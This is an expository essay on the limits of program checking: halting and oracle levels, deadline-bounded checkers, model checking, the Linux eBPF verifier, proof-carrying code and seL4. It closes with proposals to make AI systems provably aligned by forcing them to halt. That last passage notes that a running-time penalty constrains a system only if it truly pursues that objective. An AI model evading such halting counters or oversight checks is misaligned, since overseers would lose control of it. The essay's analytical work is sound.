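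R has no oracle and cannot determine what M does, but R's behaviour over all requests still depends on what M does. A question about a weak machine can therefore be as hard as one about a much stronger machine. How strong a checker the company needs depends on both the property and the targets.

Pérez-Acle found that checking confidentiality also needs two levels, although it compares only two runs. His target receives a secret bit and publishes a sequence of values. The bit stays secret if the sequence is the same for 0 and 1, even if the timing differs. Two sequences that have matched so far may differ later, and a sequence that has fallen behind may still catch up.

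To prove that one level is not enough, he reduced the question of whether a program answers every request to the question of whether a program keeps a bit secret. For any program p, he wrote a target program that holds a secret bit. If the bit is 0, the target publishes zeros forever. If the bit is 1, it runs p on one request after another and publishes a zero each time p answers. The two output sequences are the same exactly when p answers every request.

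### No level is the last

A single machine given the oracles of all the numbered levels at once could decide halting for every machine at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. But the combined oracles are still an oracle, so the diagonal argument applies with A as this combination. The machine cannot decide halting for all machines with the same combined oracle, and the jump of that oracle begins another series of levels.

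If the company somehow acquired a level-1 checker, anyone who read its few lines could see that it always stops, because it makes one query and returns a verdict. The company wouldn't need a general method for telling whether level-1 programs always stop. Such a method would require a level-2 machine, which would raise the same question again, and so on endlessly.

### Oracles that don't fit on a ladder

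Outside the numbered levels, two machines cannot always be ranked by power, and a more powerful machine cannot always decide halting for a less powerful one. A checker with oracle A can decide halting for all B-programs exactly when it can compute B′, not just B.

Stephen Kleene and Post showed in 1954 that there are two oracles, A and B, neither of which a machine can compute from the other. They built both in stages, fixing finitely many answers at each stage. Suppose a stage has to prevent a particular program from computing A by querying B. They pick a question n whose answer in A is not yet fixed, and check whether some choice of B's remaining answers would make the program return a verdict on n. If so, they fix the finitely many answers from B that the program uses, and make A's answer on n the opposite of the program's verdict. If not, the program will never return a verdict on n,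 so it fails to compute A. The next stage swaps the roles of A and B, and the stages eventually deal with every program.

Each stage depends on whether a search will ever succeed, which a halting oracle can decide, so A and B are both no harder than the halting problem. A checker with A cannot decide halting for all B-programs, since it could then compute B, and the same argument holds with A and B swapped.

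In 1944, Post looked for a recognisable problem that was undecidable but easier than the halting problem. He had candidates but could not prove that any of them qualified. Albert Muchnik in 1956 and Richard Friedberg in 1957 independently answered his question by finding two recognisable problems, neither of which reduces to the other. Their constructions need no halting oracle. An ordinary program makes provisional choices and revises them when a computation that seemed endless stops. It has to repair each requirement only finitely many times.

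A checker that uses either of these problems as an oracle is strictly more powerful than an ordinary machine, but it still cannot decide whether ordinary programs halt. If it could, it could decide every recognisable problem, including the other one of the pair, which it cannot.

There are also *low* oracles, which no ordinary machine can compute but whose jump is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. A machine with a halting oracle can build such an oracle A in stages. At each stage, it takes the next A-program and checks whether some choice of A's remaining answers would make the program stop. If so, it fixes answers that do. If not, the program will run forever whatever the remaining answers are. Further stages make A differ from everything an ordinary program can compute. The construction determines whether each A-program halts, so the machine can decide halting for all of them.

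One low oracle answers yes or no to every statement of arithmetic without contradicting itself or the standard axioms, although some of its answers are false. Programs that use this oracle are more powerful than ordinary programs, but a level-1 checker can still decide whether any of them halts. Some other oracles are weaker than the halting oracle, yet the halting problem for programs that use them is as hard as the halting problem for level-1 machines. A level-1 checker therefore cannot decide halting for these programs, even though it is strictly more powerful than they are.

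### Whether oracles could exist

Turing refused to say what his oracle was, except that it "cannot be a machine". The essay *Alan Turing* treats it as a mathematical tool for studying which problems would become solvable if others were. The essay also mentions an interpretation in which the oracle stands for human intuition, such as the ability to see that a statement is true when a formal system cannot prove it, but the theorems don't depend on this interpretation.

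Some researchers have described devices that could compute more than Turing machines can, an idea called *hypercomputation*. One imaginary device takes a minute for its first step, half a minute for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. If it simulates a program and raises a flag if the program halts, the flag shows after two minutes whether the program ever halts. No known physical process can keep speeding up in this way. The description is also incomplete, because if the device flips a switch at every step, the switch has no defined position after two minutes.

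Another proposal relies on a physical constant whose digits encode the answers to the halting problem. Reading them all would require measurements of unlimited precision. Martin Davis objected that such schemes produce uncomputable results only because their proposers assume an uncomputable input. No physical device is known to be an oracle for an undecidable problem.

Suppose a supplier offered the company a box and claimed it was a halting oracle. If the box correctly said that a program halts, the company could confirm this by running the program, but for some programs that never halt, no finite evidence would confirm the box's correct answer. A box that only stored a long enough table of answers would also pass any finite series of tests. The company would therefore have to rely on a physical theory of how the box works, which no test of the box could replace.

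An ordinary machine can imitate a level-1 checker if it is allowed to revise its verdict. It displays "never prints X" while it simulates the target, and switches to "prints X" if an X appears. The display changes at most once and is eventually right about every target, but while it shows "never prints X", nobody can tell from it whether it will change. In general, a level-1 machine can decide exactly those properties for which some ordinary machine settles on the right verdict after finitely many changes. Deciding "answers every request" requires a level-2 machine, so no ordinary machine eventually settles on the right verdict for every target.

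As far as anyone knows, every machine that the company can buy, however large, is at level 0.

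## Limits on time, memory and program size

Every machine the company can buy is also finite, which seems to remove the difficulty. The halting theorem assumes a tape that never runs out, but a real computer has a fixed amount of memory and so only finitely many configurations. A program on it must eventually print X, stop or repeat a configuration. A checker can run the target until one of these happens, so it always reaches a correct verdict. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 deterministic toy machines of one kind with three states and found that 894 perform the forbidden operation and 1,850 never do.

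The objection is correct that a machine can, in principle, determine what a laptop will do. But the checker may need more time or memory than anyone has. Once time and memory are limited, a version of the diagonal argument applies to finite machines too.

### Checking against a deadline

The simplest finite version of the company's question is whether the target prints X within T steps. Whether the target halts within T steps is the *bounded halting* problem. A checker can answer either question by running the target for T steps. With a deadline, the properties that needed different oracles in the previous section all become decidable by simulation. The checker compares two runs to find out whether a target's output reveals a secret bit within T steps, and makes N runs to find out whether the target answers each of N requests within T steps.

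The verdict covers only the time before the deadline, and the program may print X one step later. The company can rely on the verdict only if it also shuts the program down at step T. The Ethereum blockchain, for example, limits how much computation each transaction can use and stops any transaction that runs out.

If the company wants to know what its file manager will do over the next year, it would rather not wait while a checker simulates the whole year. A checker that reads the target's text might be faster, just as a checker that understands counting loops can deal with a count to 10^99 at once. Suppose that `check(p, T)` always returns the right answer to whether p prints X within T steps. The following program uses it:

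```
contrary_T:
    if check(contrary_T, T) = yes:
        stop
    else:
        print X
```

Let T be one million, and suppose the checker needs 400,000 steps to judge `contrary_T`. When `contrary_T` runs, it has the checker's verdict shortly after step 400,000. The checker is wrong either way, because `contrary_T` stops without printing X if the verdict is yes, and prints X with more than half of its time left if the verdict is no.

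A checker that simulates its target for the full million steps avoids the contradiction. At the deadline, `contrary_T` is still running its copy of the checker and has printed nothing, so the checker correctly answers "no". `contrary_T` prints X only after its copy returns the same answer, which happens after the deadline.

Pérez-Acle proves that on a random-access machine, which can go directly to any memory address as ordinary computers do, an always-right checker must spend at least a fixed fraction of T steps on some target. The fraction depends on how many steps the target needs to run one step of the checker. His claim that the checker must use essentially the whole budget is true only up to this constant factor. The theorem does not rule out a checker that is always ten times faster than simulation, but it does rule out one that takes about √T steps for every T. The paper is a single-author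 preprint, but this proof closely follows an argument from the 1960s.

`contrary_T`, the program that defeats the checker, is short even when the deadline is enormous. It contains only a copy of the checker, a few more lines and the deadline, and a deadline of 10^30 steps takes about 100 binary digits to write. So no always-right checker can run in time that grows polynomially with the length of the target's text and the written deadline. This has been proven, whereas complexity theorists believe many other problems are this hard but can't prove it.

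Certificates may not help either. A record of the run shows that a target prints X in time, but it can be as long as the run itself. Pérez-Acle points out that if every such target had a short, quickly checkable certificate, then every problem that a machine can solve in exponential time would belong to NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have such certificates. It is not known whether all these problems are in NP.

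Instead of using a fast checker, the company could run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks its erase commands. Running the program there for T steps takes about T steps of computation. In the worst case, an always-right check before installation takes nearly as many, so a check that is much faster on every program must sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

### How large a time advantage is enough

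`contrary_T` defeats checkers that are faster than their targets, but a checker with somewhat more time than its targets can simulate all of them to the end. The *time hierarchy theorem* makes this precise. In *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) sorted problems by how many steps a Turing machine with several tapes needs, and proved that machines can solve more problems with enough extra time.

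The proof uses a time limit for inputs of each length, which a machine must be able to count out. The problem is to decide whether a given machine accepts its own text within the limit. A machine with enough extra time can decide this by simulation. If some machine could decide it well within the limit, a second machine could run the first and return the opposite answer, still within the limit. Given its own text, the second machine would accept exactly when it did not accept, which is a contradiction.

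How much extra time is enough depends on how fast one machine can simulate another. The simulating machine has a fixed number of tapes, while its targets may have any number, so it has to pack a target's tapes onto its own and keep moving between them. In the 1965 paper, this could take as long as the square of the target's running time. Fred Hennie and Stearns found a much faster method a year later. Their theorem, as stated in *programming turing machines is hard* (2010), is that a machine with two tapes can do in O(t log t) steps what any machine with more tapes does in t steps. For a target that runs for 10^12 steps, the logarithm to base 2 is about 40, so the checker needs about 40 times as long as the target, multiplied by a constant. For random-access machines, a constant factor alone is enough.

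A faster processor therefore matters when there is a deadline, though it makes no difference when time is unlimited. A modest advantage in speed lets a checker decide everything about its targets' runs. If the company's checker runs on a computer a thousand times faster than the one that will run the file manager, it can simulate a day's work in about a minute and a half. But this advantage disappears if the company later moves the file manager to the faster computer.

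### Counting configurations

A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations, if those bits include its position in the program. After 2^m steps, it must have stopped or returned to an earlier configuration. If it has not printed X by then, it never will. Whether an m-bit target ever prints X is therefore a deadline question with T = 2^m.

A machine with m = 100 bits of memory, enough to store about twelve letters, has 2^100 configurations, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A checker that simulates 10^18 steps a second, roughly the rate at which the largest supercomputers do arithmetic, would need about 40,000 years. Each extra bit doubles the time, so 110 bits would take about 41 million years. For a phone with eight gigabytes of memory, the number of configurations has about 19 billion digits.

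Brute force takes forty thousand years, but a checker that reasons about the program's text will often finish much sooner. Nobody has proved that every always-right checker for 100-bit targets needs anywhere near that long. Pérez-Acle derives a lower bound proportional to 2^m, but it applies to checkers that must be right about every program with a deadline of 2^m steps, including programs that use more than m bits of memory. For m-bit targets alone, a proof that checking takes more than polynomial time would settle the famous open question of whether some problems solvable with polynomial memory cannot be solved in polynomial time.

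The bound on the checker's own memory has a firmer basis. Suppose a checker is meant to be right about every target that uses at most m bits of memory. Someone can write a target that runs the checker on the target's own text and then does the opposite of the verdict. This target needs as much memory as the checker uses on it, plus a little for the extra lines. If the total is at most m bits, the checker is wrong about a target it is meant to handle. The checker must therefore use more than m − c bits, where c depends only on the length of its own program.

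A checker with about twice its target's memory can decide everything about the target's run by simulating it. If the target has m bits of memory, the checker needs m bits to store the target's current configuration and another m to count up to 2^m steps, plus room for the texts of the two programs and some working space. The simulation may take 2^m steps.

These bounds concern targets that may run for as long as their memory allows. If a target uses a lot of memory but runs only briefly, a checker can use much less memory than the target. A 2025 theorem shows that a Turing machine can determine the result of any t-step run using only about √(t log t) squares of tape. A run of 10^12 steps may write on a trillion squares, but the checker needs only a constant multiple of a few million to determine its result. Using less memory this way takes an enormous amount of extra time.

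### Program length

Power can also mean the length of a program. Pérez-Acle measures the length of a target that searches for a sound checker's approval of itself and prints X if it finds that approval. The checker never approves the target, because the target would then print X, so the target is harmless. The target consists of the checker's text and a wrapper of fixed length. A sound checker of n bits therefore fails to approve a harmless program of n bits plus a constant.

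In his experiments, the four checkers were between 64 and 409 characters long and the wrapper added another 938 to 949, so the wrapper made up most of the omitted program. If the checker were a million characters long, the same wrapper would make the omitted program only about 0.1% longer than the checker.

A sound checker that approves every harmless program of up to n bits must itself be roughly n bits or longer. Adding rules to a checker may let it approve a harmless program it previously rejected, but the longer checker will still fail to approve some other harmless program.

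In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) had found the same relation for prediction. His predictors read the first bits of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s generated by a program, then predict the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measures a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and gives the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

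For any predictor, there is a sequence on which it is wrong every time. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor on the bits so far and writing the opposite of its prediction. Because this program is only slightly longer than the predictor, every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n.

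Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that begins with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever. The limit applies to predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, just as the limit on checkers applies to those that must approve every harmless program up to a given length.

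Legg also shows that a predictor of about n bits is enough. It contains h, the number of programs of up to n bits that generate endless sequences. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough output, then uses the next bit from one whose output matches the bits so far. Programs that eventually stop producing bits can cause wrong predictions early on, but not forever.

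A checker only slightly longer than n bits can correctly determine whether any given program of up to n bits ever prints X. It contains the number of those programs that ever print X. It runs them all in parallel until that many have done so, then reports that the others never will. But no general method can compute the number it contains, and its running time grows faster with n than any function that a program can compute.

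Legg shows that, for any consistent formal system, once n is large enough, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If such proofs existed for every n, a short program could search for one and output the predictor. This program would need only about log n bits beyond a constant, so the predictor would be much simpler than the previous theorem allows. For reasonable choices of formal system and machine, Legg puts the limit at a complexity of around 1,000 bits.

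A single short predictor is enough for sequences that can be computed within a time limit. If a program produces the nth bit of a sequence within 2^n steps from some point on, Legg's fixed-length predictor learns that sequence, however complex it is. The sequences that require long predictors therefore take too long to compute in practice. Similarly, the simulating checker for deadline questions is one short program that gives correct answers about targets of every length. The checker's length becomes an obstacle only when the targets have no deadline.

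It can also be an obstacle in a language too weak to run a Turing machine. *The Solver's Paradox for SAT* (Rosko, 2026) studies a small language of logical expressions. They combine input bits with "and", "or" and "not", and can also duplicate their input or state that some further input would make an expression true. Every expression is either true or false of a given input. Each expression also has a code made of bits, so one expression can check another by taking that expression's code and an input. The checker's own truth value is its verdict.

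For any such checker S, there is an expression, six bits longer than S, that is true of an input exactly when S is false of two copies of that input. S gives the wrong verdict on this expression when the input is the expression's own code. If the expression contains no claims about further inputs, a finite truth table gives the right verdict. But the table, when written as an expression in the same language, gives the wrong verdict on another expression six bits longer than itself.

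A checker in Rosko's language that is right about all expressions of up to n bits must be at least (n − 4)(n + 2) bits long, which is 9,792 bits for n = 100. The bound is this large partly because the language numbers input bits wastefully. The checker he constructs has more than 3^n bits, and he leaves open whether a much shorter one exists.

The argument takes only a few lines, and Rosko has verified it with the proof assistant Rocq. SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, appears only as the form of some of the misjudged claims. Rosko says his result doesn't place SAT beyond any class of machines with limited resources, though the title may suggest a result about SAT's difficulty.

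### Coin flips

`contrary_T` and Legg's contrary sequence both depend on running a copy that gives the same answer as the original. If a checker flips coins, its copy may get different flips and return a different verdict. A checker that picks its verdict with a fair coin toss is right half the time about every target, including one written to contradict it, but its verdicts give no information about the target. If a checker does better than chance on every target, a target can run a copy of the checker and use the copy's verdicts, because they are more likely to be right than wrong.

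To handle a randomised predictor, the program that generates Legg's contrary sequence can simulate the predictor, estimate how likely it is to predict each symbol next, and write the less likely one. The predictor then does no better than guessing.

With unlimited time, coin flips don't let a checker do more, since a deterministic checker can replace any randomised one that is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program. The same is true if the checker must never approve a harmful target but may run forever on harmless ones. Pérez-Acle observes that each approval follows from finitely many flips. A deterministic checker can go through all finite sequences of flips and approve a target when it finds a sequence that leads to approval. It will approve every target that the randomised checker could approve, and none of these is harmful.

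These arguments do not rule out that a checker could save time by flipping coins. A deterministic target that tries all 2^r outcomes of the checker's r flips may miss its own deadline, but a target that can also flip coins needs to run the checker only once. Suppose a checker must decide whether such a target is more likely than not to print X within T steps, and is right with probability at least 2/3. The target runs the checker and does the opposite of what it predicts. If the target is likely to print X in time, the checker answers yes with probability at least 2/3, and the target then stops without printing X. If the target is unlikely to print X in time, the checker answers no with probability at least 2/3, and the target then prints X. Both cases are contradictory, so the checker cannot be both this reliable and fast enough for the target to run it and act on its answer within T steps.

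Theorists have not found a full counterpart of the time hierarchy theorem for randomised machines. One difficulty is that the usual definition requires a machine to give one answer clearly more often than the other on every input. A machine that reverses the answers of arbitrary randomised machines may give each answer about half the time on some inputs.

### Programs written against a checker and random programs

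Pérez-Acle ran simulations to measure how often checkers fail, using target programs from two very different sources. In one set, each of eight checkers was tested on a program written to defeat it, with deadlines that started at 8 steps and doubled repeatedly up to 1,024. One checker simulated its target for the full budget of T steps, two others simulated it for T/2 and √T steps, and a fourth searched the program's text for the forbidden operation. Of the other four, one always approved, one always refused, one chose at random, and one judged programs by their length.

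The checker that simulated the whole run took T + 1 steps and was right at all eight deadlines. It was also right about 40 ordinary test cases. The other checkers were wrong at every deadline. For instance, the one that simulated T/2 steps gave its verdict at step T/2 + 1, and its opponent performed the forbidden operation two steps later. The coin-flipping checker failed because the experiment generated its flips from a fixed starting value, so its opponent could reproduce them. With truly independent flips, it would have been right about half the time.

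In the other simulation, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine with three registers, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, meaning that they performed the forbidden operation at some point. He tested each program by running it for a fixed number of steps and passing it if no violation had occurred. The table gives the results for the longest programs.

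| Steps allowed by the test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs that passed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

The 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions, but its error rate rose steadily with program length. With 64 steps, the test missed two programs in the whole sample. With 128 or more it missed none, because the latest first violation came at step 123. At every program length, at least half of the unsafe programs had their first violation by step 6.

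Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that a program written against a particular checker defeats it every time, while a program drawn at random from all instruction sequences rarely does. His numbers make the claim about random programs look stronger than it is. He left out the programs whose true status his methods could not establish, including any that commit their first violation only after a very long run. Most random programs also stop or fall into a short loop almost at once, while a file manager may run for months before it reaches some of its instructions.

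A longer test did not remove every kind of error, even on random programs. Pérez-Acle also tested whether the programs kept a secret bit, by running each with both values of the bit and comparing the two runs. For every limit from 64 to 4,096 steps, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each of these programs produced the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was ahead when the test stopped.

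Anyone who knows the length of a fixed-length test can defeat it without a diagonal argument, by writing a program that counts past that length before performing the forbidden operation. A programmer may also write such a delay for innocent reasons. `contrary_T` also defeats checkers that understand counting loops, if those checkers are fast enough, but writing it requires a working copy of the checker, not just the length of its test.

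## What can be checked when programs or verdicts are restricted

A program can do the opposite of what its checker predicts only if it can run the checker, so the company might accept only programs written in a language too weak to express the checker. It could also let the checker answer "don't know", or require suppliers to prove that their programs are harmless.

### Finite-state programs

Suppose the file manager is a controller with a fixed number of states, and each input moves it from one state to another. A checker can then decide whether any sequence of inputs makes it print X:

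```
reached = {start state}
repeat until a round adds nothing:
    add every state that some input leads to from a reached state
if any reached state prints X:
    return "can print X"
else:
    return "never prints X"
```

Every round except the last adds at least one state, so the search must end. It covers input sequences of every length, because if two sequences lead to the same state, the controller can do the same things after either one. If the controller can print X, the checker can also output a sequence of inputs that makes it print X, and a programmer can replay that sequence.

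This search is the simplest case of *model checking*, a method that computer scientists developed in the early 1980s for systems with several parts running at once. Model checkers can also check duties, such as answering every request. A finite controller that leaves a request unanswered forever must return to some earlier state while the request is waiting, so the checker looks for such a loop. Deciding whether a target answers every request requires a level-2 oracle for ordinary programs, but only another search for a finite controller. Of the 2,744 three-state models that Pérez-Acle classified, 392 answer every request and 1,452 keep the secret.

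The difficulty with model checking is the number of states. Ten components with ten states each have 10^10 combined states, and an eleventh component multiplies that by ten. By 1990, model checkers that used formulas to describe large sets of states, instead of listing each state, had handled systems with more than 10^20 states, but no known method is fast on every system.

A verdict on a system of one size may also not hold for larger ones. The company can check a protocol for three file servers and then for four, but no method can check an arbitrary protocol for every number of servers at once. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) bases a similar point about AI on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement is true of all finite structures.

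### Weak programs with undecidable properties

Some kinds of program have undecidable properties even though they are too weak to simulate a Turing machine. One example is the *context-free grammar*, a finite list of rules for rewriting symbols as strings. The rules "S becomes (S)S" and "S becomes nothing" generate all strings of matched brackets, such as (())(). A finite-state machine with a *stack*, a pile of symbols it can access only at the top, can recognise the same strings.

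A checker can decide whether a grammar generates a given string, whether it generates any string at all, and whether it generates any string that contains X. But no checker can decide whether an arbitrary grammar generates *every* string over its alphabet.

To prove this, take any program p and input x, and write the record of a halting run as a string of configurations, with every second configuration written backwards. We can then write a grammar that generates exactly the strings that are not correct records of p halting on x. A string is not a correct record if it has the wrong format, starts or ends with the wrong configuration, or contains a configuration that does not follow from the one before it.

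A stack machine can find any of these faults. To find a wrong step, it picks two neighbouring configurations, pushes the first onto the stack, and compares it with the second as it pops the symbols off. The symbols come off in reverse order, which is why every second configuration is written backwards. The machine accepts the string if at least one choice of pair reveals a fault. A standard method converts the machine into a grammar.

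If program p never stops on input x, no string is a correct record of a finished run, so the grammar generates every string. If p stops, the grammar leaves out the record of that run. A checker that could decide whether a grammar generates every string could therefore decide whether a program stops on a given input.

The stack machine could not check a whole record, because comparing one pair uses up the stack, but it only has to find one fault in one string. The property covers every string, including all possible records of p, so checking it involves an endless search for a correct record.

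*Total* languages, in which every program stops on every input, are much more powerful. Some proof assistants use such languages and ensure that programs stop by, for example, requiring each recursive call to work on a smaller piece of data than the last. If the company adopted this restriction, every target would answer every request, and a checker could settle any question about a target's behavior on a finite set of inputs by running the target on them.

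A total language also cannot express its own interpreter. Suppose a program `run(p, n)` in the language returned the result of any program `p` in the language on input `n`. Then `d(p) = run(p, p) + 1` would also be in the language, and running `d` on its own text would give `d(d) = d(d) + 1`, which no number satisfies. A checker that runs arbitrary targets therefore needs a stronger language than theirs, and no target can contain the checker.

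Even so, no checker can decide whether an arbitrary program in such a language returns 0 on every input. A total language can express the earlier program that tests whether p has stopped on x within n steps. That program doesn't contain a checker or reverse its verdict, but deciding whether it returns 0 on every input would also decide whether p ever stops on x.

The table lists the questions that a single checker can decide for every target of each kind. A grammar accepts the strings it generates, and we assume the total language can simulate a Turing machine for n steps.

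| Targets | Accepts a given input? | Accepts any input at all? | Accepts every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Context-free grammars | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Programs in a total language | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Turing machines | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

If "accepts" stands for "prints X", the middle question is whether any input makes the file manager erase the archive. A checker can decide this for a file manager that has only a stack, but not for every file manager written in a total language.

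### Checkers that may return "don't know"

If the company doesn't want to give up general-purpose languages, it can let the checker return "don't know" and refuse any program that gets this verdict. The checker that searches a rule table for X works this way if it returns "don't know" whenever it finds an X.

Better checkers of this kind replace exact values with simpler descriptions. A checker might record only that a number lies between 0 and 800, as long as the description covers every value that can occur. If none of the covered values leads to X, the target is harmless. If one does, the checker returns "don't know", because that value may never occur in a real run.

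Finer descriptions reduce the number of such verdicts but cannot eliminate them. Pérez-Acle shows that to eliminate them, descriptions of whole programs would have to separate every harmless target from every harmful one. If a checker could compute such descriptions and decide which ones belong to harmless targets, it could decide whether any target is harmless, which is undecidable.

In his *admission theorem*, P is the set of harmless programs and O is the set of programs in P that the company must admit. The other programs in P are optional. The theorem states that a gatekeeper that always answers can admit everything in O and nothing harmful exactly when there is a decidable set A such that O ⊆ A ⊆ P. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, it is enough for A to be recognisable.

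The proof is almost immediate, because the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form such a set, and a checker that decides such a set can serve as the gatekeeper. When O = P, the theorem restates a 2006 result by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges. He adds the gap between what the company must admit and what it may admit.

Whether a gatekeeper can succeed therefore depends on what the company promises its suppliers. If the only programs it promises to admit are two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper only needs to read the text. No gatekeeper can keep a promise to admit every harmless program. Making many programs optional doesn't always help. Suppose suppliers mark each program as urgent or ordinary, and the company must admit every harmless urgent one. The gatekeeper may reject any ordinary program, but it would still have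 to recognise every harmless program, because any program may arrive marked urgent.

Pérez-Acle tested very simple lists of permitted models on his finite models to measure how many acceptable ones they exclude. For safety, the list admitted only models that contain no forbidden operation. It never admitted a harmful model, but the share of harmless models it admitted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five. For confidentiality, a list of models that publish nothing admitted 35.3% of the models that keep the secret with three states and 10.9% with five. For the duty to answer, a list of models without loops excluded no acceptable models. All of these models can be checked exactly, so the exclusions result from the crudeness of the lists, not from undecidability.

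### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux uses a gatekeeper of this kind for eBPF, a system that lets users load programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, and run them there (*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, 2024). A faulty program could crash the machine, so each one must first pass a verifier. According to *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the verifier checks, among other things, that a program accesses only the memory it may use, releases any locks it takes, and always stops.

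The eBPF verifier both restricts programs and allows "don't know" verdicts. *SafeBPF* (2024) describes its two passes. The first rejects programs with unbounded loops or more than a million instructions (4,096 for users without special privileges). The second simulates the program and tracks what kind of value each register may hold. The restrictions make the task finite, but the verifier has to finish while the program is loading, so it uses approximate descriptions of these values.

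Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two blocks of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first block takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and has at most 800 − u bytes, so it cannot pass the end of the buffer. The verifier records only that u and 800 − u are each between 0 and 800. It adds the two ranges, calculates that the second block might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

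Programmers have to work around such rejections. Jia and colleagues examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to satisfy the verifier, and confirmed that every original program was safe. The most common remedy, in 27 cases, was to split a program into smaller ones. One caching program needed only two parts, but its developers had to divide it into seven. Because the sample contains only changes made in response to the verifier, it doesn't show how often the verifier rejects safe programs.

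The verdict can also depend on how a compiler translates a program. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives an example program that reads a number, adds one and returns the last bit. The source code is correct, but the verifier rejects the version compiled without optimisation.

Better engineering may fix this case, but some such cases are unavoidable for a general-purpose language. By Rice's theorem, a checker that always answers, and approves some programs but not others, must approve one program and refuse another that behaves in exactly the same way.

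### Programs that come with proofs

If a checker cannot find a proof that a program is safe, the program's supplier may be able to provide one. George Necula described this arrangement, *proof-carrying code*, in 1997. The user publishes a safety policy, and a procedure converts the policy and the program's text into a logical formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy. The supplier sends a proof of the formula with the program, and the user's machine checks the proof line by line.

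The user does not have to trust the supplier. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula changes with it. The checker then rejects the program unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program is also safe. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a small checker can approve a program that it could never have analysed on its own. The supplier has to find the proof, which can require finding a statement that stays true through every round of a loop. In early experiments with filters for network traffic, producing the proofs was the main obstacle. Some harmless programs have no proof, for the reasons that apply to every system of certificates.

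Two research systems have added proofs to eBPF. When the ordinary verifier cannot show that an operation is safe, it writes a formula stating that the program reaches the operation and the operation is unsafe. A proof that the formula contradicts itself shows that this cannot happen. One system pauses the kernel while a solver outside it looks for the proof, and the other has the compiler prepare the proofs in advance. For the program with the 800-byte buffer, the main step is to show that u + (800 − u) = 800. The whole proof takes 852 bytes and has 33 steps, 20 of which only deal with conversions between number formats. Cai and colleagues report that the two systems let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs it had previously rejected.

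They also found 13 bugs in the proof checker of one of these systems, which has about 5,000 lines of code. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and for some steps it accepted the supplied conclusion without checking it. Cai and colleagues showed that an attacker could forge a proof to get an unsafe program past a safety check. They wrote a replacement, Keel, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid refutations. In their tests, it rejected the forged proofs and ran faster than the original. But the user must still trust the part of the verifier that writes the formula and the compiler that translates Keel.

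### What the seL4 proof covered

Proofs can cover much larger programs. seL4 is a *microkernel*, a small operating-system kernel that leaves most services to separate programs. Its developers produced a machine-checked proof that its C code always behaves as an abstract specification requires. This implies, for example, that the kernel never crashes if the proof's assumptions hold.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code. People wrote it by hand and a machine checked it. The project took about 25 person-years, including designing and implementing the kernel and doing much new research.

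*seL4*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, states that the proof assumed the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. Later work extended the guarantee to the compiled program, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The seL4 project still tests the kernel, partly because tests can reveal faults in code that the proof assumes is correct.

The developers designed seL4 with the proof in mind, so their success doesn't show that anyone could do the same for an arbitrary kernel. The same method would also be too expensive for a system a hundred times larger. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* outlines how a verified kernel could help provide assurance about systems of around a million lines of code. A kernel that reliably keeps programs apart reduces the work, because a program without access to the archive needs no proof that it leaves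 the archive alone.

### AI systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers build AI systems from components with proven properties and make sure that the systems always halt. Melo, Máximo and colleagues expanded on the proposal in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume a *judge*, a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. An AI system is *aligned* in their sense if the judge approves its output for every input. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that decides this for arbitrary systems. But if a developer starts with aligned components and combines them only by operations that preserve alignment, every resulting system is aligned.

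Many such combinations are still guaranteed to halt. A layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so a finite stack of layers always halts. Putting the network in a loop can remove the guarantee. A language model that generates text until it produces an end marker, or an agent that calls the model repeatedly, might never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

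They also suggest giving the system an objective with a penalty for running time that grows until it exceeds any possible reward. An external counter works whatever the system pursues, but this penalty makes the system stop only if it really pursues that objective, which is another property of its behaviour that somebody would have to verify.

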